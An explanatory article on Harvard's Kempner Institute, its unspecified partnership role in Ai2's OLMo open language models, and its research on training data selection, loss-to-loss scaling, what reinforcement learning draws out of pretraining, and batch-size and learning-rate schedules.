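# Harvard's Kempner Institute and the Science of Training Open Language Models

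## What is the Kempner Institute, and what did it contribute to OLMo?

The Kempner Institute for the Study of Natural and Artificial Intelligence is a research centre at Harvard University. Its researchers study intelligence in both brains and machines, on the premise that each field can explain something about the other. In February 2024 the institute was one of several partners in the release of OLMo (Open Language Model), a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle. Ai2 published the model with the data, code and records of its training, and Kempner researchers have since used parts of that material to study how language models learn.

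According to the Kempner Institute's timeline, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation of Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, announced a founding grant of $500 million in December 2021. The institute opened in September 2022 under two co-directors, the computer scientist Sham Kakade and the neuroscientist Bernardo Sabatini. Kakade works on the mathematics of machine learning, including the optimization methods that train neural networks. He came to Harvard from the University of Washington in spring 2022, according to the institute's *Sham Kakade* profile.

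The institute's computing cluster largely sets it apart from an ordinary university department. The cluster started in February 2023 with 144 A100s, a type of graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that does most of the arithmetic in AI training. *Massive Increase of Computing Power for Kempner Institute at Harvard* (John, 2026) describes an expansion, due for completion that spring, that adds 424 H200s and 192 RTX PRO 6000s to the existing 144 A100s and 384 H100s. This brings the total to 1,144 GPUs, with a capacity of 1.79 quintillion operations per second. Elise Porter, the institute's executive director, told John that most institutions would have to stop all other work for months to run one large project. The Kempner can now give a single project nearly 400 H200s while other work continues.

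### How a language model learns

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its parameters. A "7B" model has about 7 billion of them. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and in pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, it learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. The loss measures how badly it does this. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

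$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that in fact came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69. At one tenth, the loss is about 2.3.

At each training step, the model processes a batch of text, and the training program adjusts each parameter slightly to lower the loss. The learning rate controls the size of these adjustments. The program periodically saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, so that engineers can restart after a crash and researchers can examine the model partway through training. Post-training then shapes the pretrained model's behaviour, for instance by showing it good answers to imitate or by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for answers that pass some test.

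Because a big pretraining run is expensive, developers want to know beforehand what it will achieve. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to cheaper runs, that predicts loss from model size and amount of data. A common form is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

with $N$ parameters, $D$ training tokens and five constants to fit. $E$ is the loss that would remain however large the model and the dataset grew, and the two fractions are the price of a finite model and of finite data. The compute for a run is roughly $6ND$ FLOPs (single arithmetic operations), the rule of thumb that Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, use to compare models. For a 7B model on 2.46 trillion tokens, the size of the main OLMo run, that comes to about $10^{23}$.

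### What Ai2 released

Language models differ in how much access they give outsiders. With a closed model, outsiders can only send text through a company's interface and read the reply. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's parameters, or weights, though its training data may be secret. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and usually intermediate checkpoints.

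Real releases fall at many points in between. *Accelerating the Science of Language Models* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024), the paper that accompanied OLMo, reviews earlier ones. Mixtral came as weights with a brief report. MosaicML described the composition of the data behind its MPT model but did not release the data, and Falcon's developers published part of theirs. Pythia and BLOOM already had public code, checkpoints and data, so OLMo was not the first fully open model. The paper does not claim it was, but it does identify a gap in quality. On eight tests of commonsense reasoning and general knowledge, OLMo 7B averaged 69.3%, close to the 70.5% of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 at the same size and well above Pythia's 63.0%. It was weaker on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions across many subjects, where the pretrained model scored 28.3% and guessing gives 25%. A revised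 version soon reached 52%.

Ai2 released four variants of the 7B model, which differed in architecture, optimizer or hardware, and one 1B model, each trained on at least 2 trillion tokens. It also released the training and evaluation code, the training logs, and more than 500 checkpoints per base model, one for every 1,000 steps. The dataset, Dolma, was published too and contains about 2.7 trillion tokens from 4.4 billion documents. About 82% of the tokens come from web pages, and the rest from code, Reddit, scientific papers, books and Wikipedia.

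The means to reconstruct each training batch is probably the most useful item for research. The team joined the documents end to end, cut the result into pieces of 2,048 tokens, and shuffled the pieces the same way for every run. Each batch held about 2,048 pieces, or about 4 million tokens. Because the order is public, researchers can list the tokens that the model trained on between any two checkpoints, which nobody outside Meta can do for Llama 2. For example, they can list the roughly 4 billion tokens between steps 100,000 and 101,000.

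Groeneveld and colleagues say they trained the models on two clusters, partly to check that their code worked equally well on AMD and NVIDIA chips. One was LUMI, a public supercomputer in Finland, where they used up to 1,024 AMD GPUs. The other came from MosaicML, part of Databricks, and had 216 NVIDIA A100s. By 2 trillion tokens, the runs on the two clusters scored almost the same.

### What the record shows of the Kempner's part

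No Harvard machine appears in that account. In the acknowledgments, Groeneveld and colleagues write that a partnership with AMD, CSC (the Finnish centre that hosts LUMI) and the Kempner made "the experimental components of this work" possible. They specify that AMD and CSC helped through the use of LUMI, but they don't say what the Kempner contributed. They also thank Kakade, among other teammates and close collaborators, for discussions and feedback. He is not an author of the paper, and none of its authors lists a Harvard affiliation.

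The announcements from the same day are no more specific. Ai2 wrote in its press release that a collaboration with the Kempner and other partners had made the work possible "in part". Representatives of AMD, CSC and Databricks each contributed a statement about the machines or software they had supplied, but nobody from the Kempner did. Ai2's launch post, *OLMo*, has one line thanking all the partners. The Kempner's timeline of its history does not include OLMo.

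No public record shows whether the Kempner supplied compute, staff time or experiments of its own. "Experimental components" sounds more like test runs than the final training, and the Ai2 team needed many test runs to choose OLMo's architecture, optimizer and data mixture. A cluster of 144 A100s, the size of the Kempner's when it opened a year earlier, would suit that work. Kakade had also come from the University of Washington, where several of OLMo's authors are based, so the link may have begun as a personal one. These inferences are conjecture. The evidence supports calling the Kempner a named partner whose contribution to the experiments is unspecified, but not calling OLMo a Harvard model or Kakade one of its builders.

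### From minOLMo to Olmicro

Harvard's use of Ai2's work is better documented than its contributions to it. On 5 April 2024, two months after OLMo's release, the researcher David Brandfonbrener copied its code and removed the parts that spread training over many machines. The Kempner made its own copy of his version on 22 April and developed it further. The resulting code, *minOLMo* (2024), is meant for researchers who want to read and run a language model's code on a single GPU. Its documentation includes instructions for sweeps, which are sets of runs with different settings. This suggests that people at the institute wanted it for experiments as well as for teaching. As of February 2025, no GitHub user had starred or copied the repository. The studies in which Kempner researchers built on OLMo's code better show how useful the release was to them.

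Ai2 meanwhile came to rely on other machines. Walsh and colleagues trained OLMo 2, a family of 7B, 13B and 32B models, on two Ai2 clusters, one with 1,024 H100s in Texas and one with 1,280 in Iowa, provided by Google Cloud. They split the work into pretraining, which took at least 90% of the compute, and a short "mid-training" stage on the best web documents, curated sources and synthetic mathematics. They again released the data, code and logs, this time with thousands of checkpoints. Their acknowledgments thank Google, the hosting company Cirrascale, Microsoft Azure and a US government programme for research computing, but don't mention Kakade or the Kempner, Ai2's partner in 2024.

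Olmo 3 followed in November 2025, in 7B and 32B sizes. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every stage, checkpoint and data point from the development of the models, which they call the model flow. This includes the 6-trillion-token pretraining mix, the 9-trillion-token pool behind it, and a 150-billion-token sample for people with less compute. They post-trained the base model in several ways. Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. The RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, so that researchers can study how pretraining data affect the results of reinforcement learning. Producing the 32B Think model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s, or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The Kempner's entire expanded cluster has about as many GPUs, of four different types.

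*Olmo 3* lists authors from nine institutions, none of them Harvard. The two institutes did stay in touch. Hannaneh Hajishirzi, then co-leader of the OLMo project, presented the new models and the model flow in *OLMo 3*, a talk in the Kempner's seminar series on 30 January (Hajishirzi, 2026). The invitation suggests shared interests but is weak evidence of joint work.

By the end of March she was on her way to Microsoft, along with Ai2's former chief executive, Ali Farhadi, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*. In May, at least ten former Ai2 people were at Microsoft. GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team* lists among them Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Luca Soldaini and Kyle Lo, who formed the core of the team behind the first three generations of OLMo. Funding contributed to the departures.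 Ai2's main funder, the Fund for Science and Technology, was replacing its yearly budget with grants for particular proposals, and people with knowledge of the matter told GeekWire that they expected it to favour applications of AI over open foundation models. Bill Hilf, who chairs Ai2's board, said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit."

Ai2 still releases fully open language models, and the newest are small. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, of 30 November 2026, presents five base models from 275M to 2.7B parameters, along with their training data, code and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. Their design builds on Olmo Hybrid, a March 2026 model. Four fifths of the layers are recurrent and carry a running summary of the text, while one fifth use attention, which gives the model direct access to earlier tokens. All five models follow the same recipe so that researchers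 can compare them fairly. A trend line through the four smaller models predicted the largest model's benchmark score to within 0.3 points.

| Release | Sizes | Training tokens | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, February 2024 | 1B, 7B | 2 trillion or more | LUMI (AMD GPUs) and MosaicML (A100s) |
| OLMo 2, from late 2024 | 7B, 13B, 32B | 4.05, 5.6 and 6.6 trillion | two Ai2 clusters (H100s) |
| Olmo 3, November 2025 | 7B, 32B | up to about 6 trillion | 1,024 H100s for the 32B model |
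| Olmicro, November 2026 | 275M to 2.7B | 0.6 to 5.3 trillion | 8 B300s for the smallest model, 128 for the largest |

The models' small sizes are an advantage for a university laboratory. Pretraining the 275M model takes about a day on a single server with eight GPUs, and the 2.7B model takes a week on sixteen such servers, which a cluster like the Kempner's can provide.

It is harder to tell whether Ai2 will train another fully open model on the scale of Olmo 3. On the day it released Olmicro, Ai2 wrote that its commitment to broadly accessible research "remains unchanged". It has funding for this work through a five-year, $152 million project with the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker NVIDIA, led by Noah Smith, a long-standing OLMo leader who stayed. On the project page, *NSF OMAI*, Ai2 promises further open models that build on Olmo and on Molmo, its family of models for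 images and video. In *OMAI compute now live*, about the project's new cluster, Ai2 described its language and multimodal work as converging, so the successor to Olmo 3 may well not be a pure language model.

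## What have its studies found about training data?

In 2024 and 2025, Kempner researchers used the OLMo code to train several hundred small models on public datasets, varying the data between runs to study its effects. This work led to three studies, and Sham Kakade is an author of all three. The first is about how to choose training text, the second is about how losses on different datasets relate, and the third is about what reinforcement learning does with material from pretraining.

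### Choosing text with two small models

Developers filter web text before training, usually with a general notion of quality. Brandfonbrener, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CoLoR-Filter*, proposed a filter for a particular target, such as books or exam questions. They start from a huge general corpus and a small sample $D$ of the target, and look for the set $S$ of corpus texts that would best prepare a model for $D$. Bayes' rule turns this into a question about the texts themselves:

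$$-\log \Pr(D\mid S) = -\log \Pr(S\mid D) + \log \Pr(S) - \log \Pr(D).$$

The last term is the same whatever $S$ is. The other two compare how probable the chosen texts are to a learner that has seen the target and to one that has not. An exact calculation would average over every possible setting of a model's parameters, which nobody can do, so the researchers put one trained model in place of each average. The first auxiliary model, $\theta_{\text{marg}}$, learns from ordinary corpus text. The second, $\theta_{\text{cond}}$, is a copy of it with some further training on the target sample. If each text also counts independently of the others, every text $x$ gets its own score:

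$$s(x) = -\log p(x\mid\theta_{\text{cond}}) + \log p(x\mid\theta_{\text{marg}}).$$

The score is the second model's loss on the text minus the first's, and the filter keeps the texts with the lowest scores. The further training raises the loss on most web text because that text is unlike the target, so many of the selected texts are those whose loss rose least. With books as the target, a passage of fictional dialogue from the best 3% scored 0.40, and an advertisement near the middle of the ranking scored 0.73.

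The corpus was C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and both auxiliary models had 150M parameters. For one target, the researchers used 25 million tokens of Project Gutenberg books. For the other, they used training questions from the eight multiple-choice tests on which Ai2 had evaluated OLMo. They then compared 1.2B-parameter models trained on the selected text with one of the same size trained on 25 billion randomly chosen tokens. The models trained on selected text matched it on books with 25 times less data and on the tests with 11 times less.

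The saving in compute is smaller, because scoring text also takes compute. When the filter kept one text in 16, the large model needed about 1.5 billion tokens to match the random model on books. If one unit is the compute for one pass of a billion tokens through a small model, training the first auxiliary model took about 9 units, scoring the candidates took 48 and training the large model took 25. The total is 82 units, against 412 for the random model, a fivefold saving. On the tests, the saving was about 2.5-fold. A developer who trains several models on the same selection has to score the text only once.

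The 1.2B model did better with a smaller, more strictly selected set of text. It averaged 57.6% on the eight tests when trained on 10 billion tokens, the best 1 in 16, and 56.5% when trained on 25 billion, the best 1 in 7. Random text gave 53.1%. Comparing the two models also matters, because at 150M parameters, selecting text by the second model's loss alone did no better than selecting it at random.

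The method's limits follow from its design. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues used C4 as the target, the filter gave no gain, so it does not find text that is good for everything. It beat the classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, a well-known collection of educational web pages, but they acknowledge that this is not surprising, because only their filter was aimed at the tests. And because it scores texts one by one, it can choose many that are alike.

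### Predicting one dataset's losses from another's

A scaling law holds only for the dataset on which someone fitted it. A laboratory that changes its data would, on the face of it, have to repeat all its small runs. Later in 2024 Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found a way to carry most of the old law over. Take two models with the same number of parameters and the same number of training tokens, one trained on each dataset. Their losses are related by

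$$L_1 \approx K\,(L_0 - E_0)^{\kappa} + E_1.$$

$L_0$ is the first model's loss on the first dataset, and $L_1$ is the second model's loss on the second. $E_0$ and $E_1$ are the values of the scaling-law constant $E$ for the two datasets, so $L_0 - E_0$ is the part of the loss that scale can still reduce. $K$ makes this part larger or smaller, and the exponent $\kappa$ determines whether it falls faster or more slowly on the second dataset than on the first.

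As an invented example, let $K = 0.9$, $\kappa = 1.1$, $E_0 = 1.8$ and $E_1 = 0.8$. If the loss on the first dataset is 3.0, the removable part is $3.0 - 1.8 = 1.2$, and the formula gives a loss of $0.9 \times 1.2^{1.1} + 0.8$, or about 1.90, on the second. If a larger run lowers the first loss to 2.4, the formula gives about 1.31 for the second. The removable part falls by half on the first dataset and by slightly more than half on the second, because $\kappa$ is above 1.

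The evidence came from 528 models, 88 on each of six datasets, with 20M to 1.7B parameters. The datasets ranged from general web pages to mathematics to pure code. The researchers fitted the curves to these models, then trained one 3.3B model per dataset with 20 times the compute of the largest fitted run. The curves extrapolated well to these larger models. Across all dataset pairs, $\kappa$ lay between 0.88 and 1.13. Both extremes came from pairing StarCoder, which is all code, with SlimPajama, which is mostly web text. $K$ varied more, from 0.55 to 1.72.

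The formula implies that the best model size for a given budget does not depend on the data. With a fixed budget of $C = 6ND$ operations, a developer who trains a larger model must use less text. Because $L_1$ rises whenever $L_0$ rises, the split between $N$ and $D$ that gives the lowest loss on the first dataset also gives the lowest loss on the second. Brandfonbrener and colleagues report that this "roughly holds" across their six datasets, where the best size at the largest budget of the main sweep was around 750M. They expect that it may fail for other pairs of datasets. The 3.3B runs can't test this because they include only one size at that budget.

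Translating a scaling law from another dataset means fewer training runs are needed to fit a law for a new one. A law fitted from scratch to eight runs on a new dataset explained between 45% and 97.5% of the variation among all 88 models trained on it. A law translated from another dataset using the same eight runs explained about 99%, almost as much as one fitted to all 88. The method's weak point is that $E_0$ and $E_1$ cannot be observed directly, and the researchers suspect that errors in estimating them will make the predictions fail at larger scales.

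A single model's losses on two datasets follow a similar curve. Models trained on web text with little code kept improving on web text while their gains on code shrank. Even at the predicted end of the curve, they would do much worse on code than a model trained on code.

All 528 models shared one architecture and one recipe. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) tested this second kind of curve on over 6,000 checkpoints with different architectures, tokenizers and training settings. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially. Changing the model's size, changing the optimizer settings, or replacing a Llama-style transformer with Mamba, which processes text quite differently, barely moved it. So two models trained on the same data to the same training loss should do about equally well on other tasks, however they are built. The formula fitted less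 well at high losses, early in training. The checkpoints don't bear on the claim about the best model size, because that claim rests on pairs of models trained on different data.

### What reinforcement learning brings out

The third study, *Echo Chamber* (2025), examined post-training. By 2025 reinforcement learning was the standard way to improve a model's mathematical ability, but researchers mostly studied it on models with undisclosed pretraining data. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues instead pretrained 150M- and 1B-parameter models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical text.

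The mixtures included up to three large sets of solved problems, each in a style that a program can recognise. The solutions in TinyGSM are short programs. OpenMathInstruct1 also has programs, but in a different format, and OpenMathInstruct2 has solutions in ordinary language. After pretraining, a model answered in a blend of these styles. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with a reward of 1 for the right final answer and 0 otherwise.

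During its first pass through the questions, a 150M-parameter model pretrained on all three datasets went from mixing formats to using the TinyGSM format almost exclusively, and it made most of its gain in accuracy.

A format that starts out less common can still come to dominate. In one run, 62% of the pretrained model's answers had the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% the TinyGSM format, yet TinyGSM took over. To see how this can happen, suppose that TinyGSM answers were right 60% of the time and OpenMathInstruct1 answers 20% (these accuracies are invented). Of every 100 answers, about 17 would then earn a reward in the TinyGSM format and 12 in the OpenMathInstruct1 format, and each further round of training would widen the gap. Expert iteration, a method that goes back to the original model in every round, produced only a mild shift, which is consistent with this explanation.

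When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, however, reinforcement learning drove the model to the OpenMathInstruct1 format, even though it began with a similar blend of formats and its TinyGSM answers were again more accurate. Its accuracy fell towards the end and finished below the first model's. The two pretrained models' answers alone gave little reason to expect opposite outcomes.

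Model size also mattered. A 1B model pretrained on the same three sets as the first 150M model shifted to writing solutions in ordinary language, even though this format had been its rarest and was less accurate than TinyGSM at the start. The 1B model ended up more accurate than the 150M model.

The collapse also reduced the model's range, which researchers measure with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. In the first 150M run, pass@1 rose but pass@64 slipped towards the end. A stronger penalty for drifting away from the pretrained model kept pass@64 stable and preserved some of the other formats, with about the same pass@1. This suggests that at least part of the loss of variety depends on the training settings.

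Reinforcement learning changed more than the format of the answers. After training on the easy GSM8K questions, the 1B model pretrained on all three sets of solved problems rose from 33.4% to 43.8% on MATH-500, a set of much harder competition problems. A 1B model pretrained with TinyGSM as its only set of solved problems rose from 4.8% to 9.6%. The model with the larger gain in percentage points was the one whose pretraining data included problems in the style of MATH-500.

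### Does reinforcement learning only amplify?

*Echo Chamber* is part of an ongoing debate about whether reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at giving answers it could already produce, or can also teach it something new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made the best-known case for the first view. It compared open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning, including base models of 7B to 32B parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and then overtook them, leading by about nine points on one mathematics benchmark at 128 attempts.

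A simple example shows how training can raise pass@1 but lower pass@64. If a model solves each of two problems one time in ten, and training makes it always solve the first and never the second, pass@1 rises from 10% to 50%, while pass@64 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems, to rule out lucky guesses. The original model answered 25 of these problems correctly, and for 24 of them it gave at least one solution with valid reasoning.

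Kakade and other Harvard researchers have since revised this account. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1B model on 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2's data and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, though some runs on such early checkpoints did not improve and are excluded from the reported figures. Pass@32 also rose. The familiar narrowing appeared only when they fine-tuned the model on worked solutions before applying reinforcement learning, as developers usually do. They suggest that the worked solutions had already shown the model what it would otherwise have found through reinforcement learning.

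This seems to conflict with *Echo Chamber*, where pass@64 fell without a separate fine-tuning stage. A likely explanation is that the models in that earlier study were pretrained on millions of worked solutions, many of them generated from GSM8K's own training questions, which had much the same effect as fine-tuning. The two studies agree that data is important. For harder competition problems, Bansal and colleagues found that adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text to pretraining increased the gain from reinforcement learning much more than increasing the model's size to 4B parameters did.

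Other work from 2026 has found evidence that reinforcement learning strengthens abilities a model already has and evidence that it adds to them, sometimes within one paper. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5B model got right only after reinforcement learning. Before that training, the model could solve all of them within 64 tries. But in a longer run that continued 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which looks like a real but modest improvement in reasoning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used chess, where an engine can verify each move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning strengthened good moves that the model already tended to make. On hard puzzles, it brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also reinforced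 wrong ones.

The best evidence for new ability comes from richer tasks or richer rewards. *KARL* (2026) describes a model trained to search through documents over many steps. The trained model's best result in two attempts beat the original model's best in sixteen. But sixteen attempts is not many, since the models in Yue and colleagues' study often needed far more to catch up. In *ExpRL*, Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026) took mathematics problems that a 4B model had failed all 64 times and gave partial credit for progress towards a reference solution that the model never saw. This raised pass@k on problems where a right-or-wrong reward gives the model almost nothing to learn from. However, some of the new information came from the people who wrote the reference solutions.

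Researchers disagree partly about what should count as new. A language model gives almost any string of text some tiny probability, so the original model would solve everything with enough attempts, and whether it could already solve a problem depends on how many attempts one allows. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) contrasts the point that a model cannot reinforce an answer it never samples with Liu and colleagues' argument in *ProRL* that long enough training solves problems the original model did not solve even with extensive sampling. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still describes the question as debated and cites work that traces most of the effect to a few decisive tokens in each answer.

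Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer depends on what the original model can already do. If the model sometimes produces whole solutions, reinforcement learning amplifies them. If it has the component skills but rarely combines them, the difficulty is in combining them. If it lacks the skills, it must first acquire them. This reconciles most of the conflicting results. In Qu's own tests on three small models, however, reinforcement learning did not always find the combination, even when the model had mastered the components.

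### Small models and narrow tasks

The Kempner studies are open to criticism because their models were very small. Each 3.3B-parameter run used about $10^{21}$ operations, a hundredth of what Ai2 used for the main OLMo run in 2024, and companies now train with far more.

Ai2 has directly tested how well small runs predict larger ones, at least for choosing data. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models, covering 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4M to 1B parameters, and three random seeds. They ranked the corpora by the scores of the 150M models and compared that ranking with the results at 1B. The two agreed on which corpus was better for about 80% of pairs. Eight methods of fitting scaling laws did no better for the same compute. Those methods fit each corpus separately, so the result isn't evidence against translating a scaling law from one dataset to another.

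An 80% success rate supports the practice behind CoLoR-Filter, in which 150M models choose data for a 1.2B one, but it also means one wrong choice in five, even though the step from 150M to 1B is small. The success of small runs also depends heavily on the test. They predicted results on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, with a tiny fraction of the full compute, but results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, were nearly unpredictable until the 1B runs themselves. This is a reason to give little weight to CoLoR-Filter's BoolQ scores, which ranged from 48.3% to 59.8% at 1.2B depending on how strictly the filter selected data.

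In reinforcement learning, only some findings from small models hold for larger ones. *Echo Chamber* recorded a loss of range at 150M parameters, and Yue and colleagues found the same loss in 32B models, so it is not limited to small models. But the format that models settled on changed between 150M and 1B, so a small model is not a reliable guide to the format a large one will settle on.

The narrow range of tasks is a harder objection to answer. CoLoR-Filter and loss-to-loss prediction used multiple-choice tests, and *Echo Chamber* used mathematics problems with a single checkable answer. Studies of chess and document search have widened the evidence on reinforcement learning a little, but a program can still score the results in both. None of these experiments measured whether training on open-ended work, where no program can mark the answer, narrows a model in the same way.

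## Can the course of pretraining be predicted?

Scaling laws and loss-to-loss prediction forecast the final loss of a run whose training recipe is already settled. They don't help developers choose the recipe, especially the learning rate, the batch size and how to change both during training, which developers mostly settle by trial and error. On 8 July 2026, in an invited talk at ICML, a large machine learning conference, Sham Kakade argued that much of what works can be predicted with the quadratic model, which replaces the real loss with a bowl-shaped function simple enough to analyse exactly. ICML's abstract of the talk, *How Far Can Quadratics Take Us?*, lists the results he built on this model: estimates of how batch size should grow, two new training schedules, and limits on what momentum can do. Kakade made a stronger claim in *Kempner Institute Co-Director's ICML Plenary Showcases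 Broad Science-of-Pretraining Effort* (Lang, 2026), an article on the institute's own website, where he said the model "tells you which run will win, and by how much."

### A noisy bowl

The smallest quadratic model has one parameter, $\theta$, and the loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$, which is lowest at $\theta = 0$. The slope of this loss is $\theta$ itself, but the training program only has a noisy estimate of the slope (the gradient), because each batch is a small sample of the text. Suppose the noise $\xi$ has variance $1/B$, where $B$ is the batch size. With learning rate $\eta$, one training step is

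$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta(\theta + \xi) = (1-\eta)\,\theta - \eta\,\xi.$$

Each step shrinks the average error by a factor of $1-\eta$ and adds fresh noise. In the long run the two effects balance, and $\theta$ jitters around zero with variance

$$\frac{\eta}{B(2-\eta)}.$$

At $\eta = 0.1$ and $B = 1$ the variance is 0.0526. Halving the learning rate lowers it to 0.0256, and doubling the batch instead lowers it to 0.0263. The two changes also shrink the average error at nearly the same rate per sample. Two samples allow either two steps at $\eta = 0.05$, which multiply the average error by $0.95^2 = 0.9025$, or one step at $\eta = 0.1$ with the doubled batch, which multiplies it by 0.9. Lowering the learning rate and enlarging the batch are therefore nearly interchangeable, but enlarging the batch takes half as many steps. With enough chips to process the larger batch in parallel,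 training finishes sooner for the same amount of arithmetic.

A larger batch also permits a higher learning rate at the same level of noise, which again saves steps. But if $\eta$ goes above 2, each step overshoots zero and lands farther from it than it started. Once the learning rate reaches this limit, a still larger batch removes noise that hardly matters. The critical batch size is the batch size at which the savings run out.

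### How large a batch is worth using

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) gave this idea a measurable definition in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* Suppose a run reaches a target loss in 10,000 steps with batches of 256 sequences. With perfect scaling, batches ten times as large would cut that to 1,000 steps. The critical batch size is the one at which the run needs 20% more steps than perfect scaling predicts, so if the run with larger batches takes 1,200 steps, the critical batch size is 2,560 sequences.

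They trained models of 85M to 1.2B parameters on C4. When the training data grew in proportion to the model, the critical batch size grew as $N^{0.47}$, so it nearly tripled for a model ten times as large. When they held the data at about 3 billion tokens, it grew only as $N^{0.087}$, or by about a fifth for the same increase in model size. Training a single 302M model for longer also raised it. The critical batch size therefore depends much more on the amount of data than on the size of the model. Their theory for linear regression also predicts growth with data, with an exponent below one half when noise dominates. A developer with more data can thus spread the run over more chips without wasting compute. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) later used the fitted law to set its batch sizes at least 20% below the predicted critical value.

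Ai2 tested this on OLMo, whose public checkpoints and data allowed a method that needed less compute. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) started several short runs from the same checkpoint, each with a different batch size, and looked for the largest batch whose loss still matched the others after 2 billion tokens. The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The curves for the 1B and 7B models looked alike, which supports the Harvard finding about model size. The growth over time agrees less clearly with the Harvard work, since Merrill and colleagues could not tell whether a curve that levels off would produce the roughly square-root growth that Zhang and colleagues had found across whole runs.

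One of their results counts against the simplest quadratic model. An older formula estimates the critical batch size from gradient noise, assuming that the loss is a bowl equally steep in every direction and that the optimizer takes plain gradient steps. On OLMo, its estimate was too low by several orders of magnitude. This failure doesn't directly apply to the Kempner work, which allows the steepness to vary between directions, but it is a reason for caution about numerical estimates from overly simple quadratic models.

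### Trading learning rate for batch size

Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a run, often along a cosine curve. The example above suggests enlarging the batch instead. But developers normally train language models with Adam, an optimizer that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. When noise dominates, doubling the batch shrinks gradients by a factor of $\sqrt2$, so Adam's steps grow by the same factor and developers have to adjust the learning rate to compensate.

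This gives the rule in Meterez, Morwani and colleagues (2025), *Seesaw*. Wherever the ordinary schedule would halve the learning rate, Seesaw divides it by $\sqrt2$ and doubles the batch. More generally, a cut by a factor of $\alpha$ becomes

$$\eta \to \eta/\sqrt{\alpha}, \qquad B \to \alpha B.$$

The batch therefore grows exactly as fast as the original learning rate would have fallen. If that learning rate follows $\cos(\pi t/2T)$ over $T$ steps, the run shortens to $2T/\pi$ steps, a reduction of $1 - 2/\pi$, or about 36%.

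The researchers tested the rule with the OLMo code on models of 150M, 300M and 600M parameters. They used 20 tokens per parameter, the "Chinchilla" ratio, which is a common rule of thumb for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of compute. At the estimated critical batch size, the smallest model ended at a loss of 3.0346 with Seesaw and 3.0353 with the cosine schedule, and the largest at 2.7132 and 2.7128. Seesaw took about 36% fewer steps, as calculated. This saves time but not compute, and it requires more chips towards the end of the run.

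The theory also predicted failures. It implies that any schedule that enlarges the batch more aggressively than Seesaw will become unstable, and in tests at 150M parameters such schedules did worse. The assumption that noise dominates no longer holds past the critical batch size, where Seesaw did worse than the cosine schedule by a margin that grew with the batch size.

Merrill and colleagues had already proposed a different rule, which doubles the batch and raises the learning rate by a factor of $\sqrt2$ whenever the critical batch size has grown enough. They trained a 1B OLMo model this way on 608 billion tokens, doubling the batch twice, and then lowered the learning rate to zero over another 50 billion. The model reached a loss of 2.543, against 2.549 for a small fixed batch, with 43% fewer steps, although the small-batch model did slightly better on the answers to test questions. Meterez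 and colleagues argue that this rule must eventually make training diverge because, under their assumptions, it doubles Adam's effective step each time, whereas Seesaw keeps it constant. Both can be right, because two doublings may be too few to make training diverge. Ai2's experiment also doesn't settle which adjustment is best, because, as *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) points out, this way of measuring the critical batch size assumes the square-root rule.

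### Training without a fixed end

A cosine schedule has another drawback: developers must choose the length of the run in advance. A model halfway through a long schedule is well behind one that has completed a schedule half as long. The quadratic model suggests that averaging the language model's parameters over recent steps could help. If $\theta$ jitters around zero, the average of its recent positions is closer to zero than most of the positions themselves. Averaging can therefore remove much of the noise that a falling learning rate would otherwise remove, and it works wherever the run stops.

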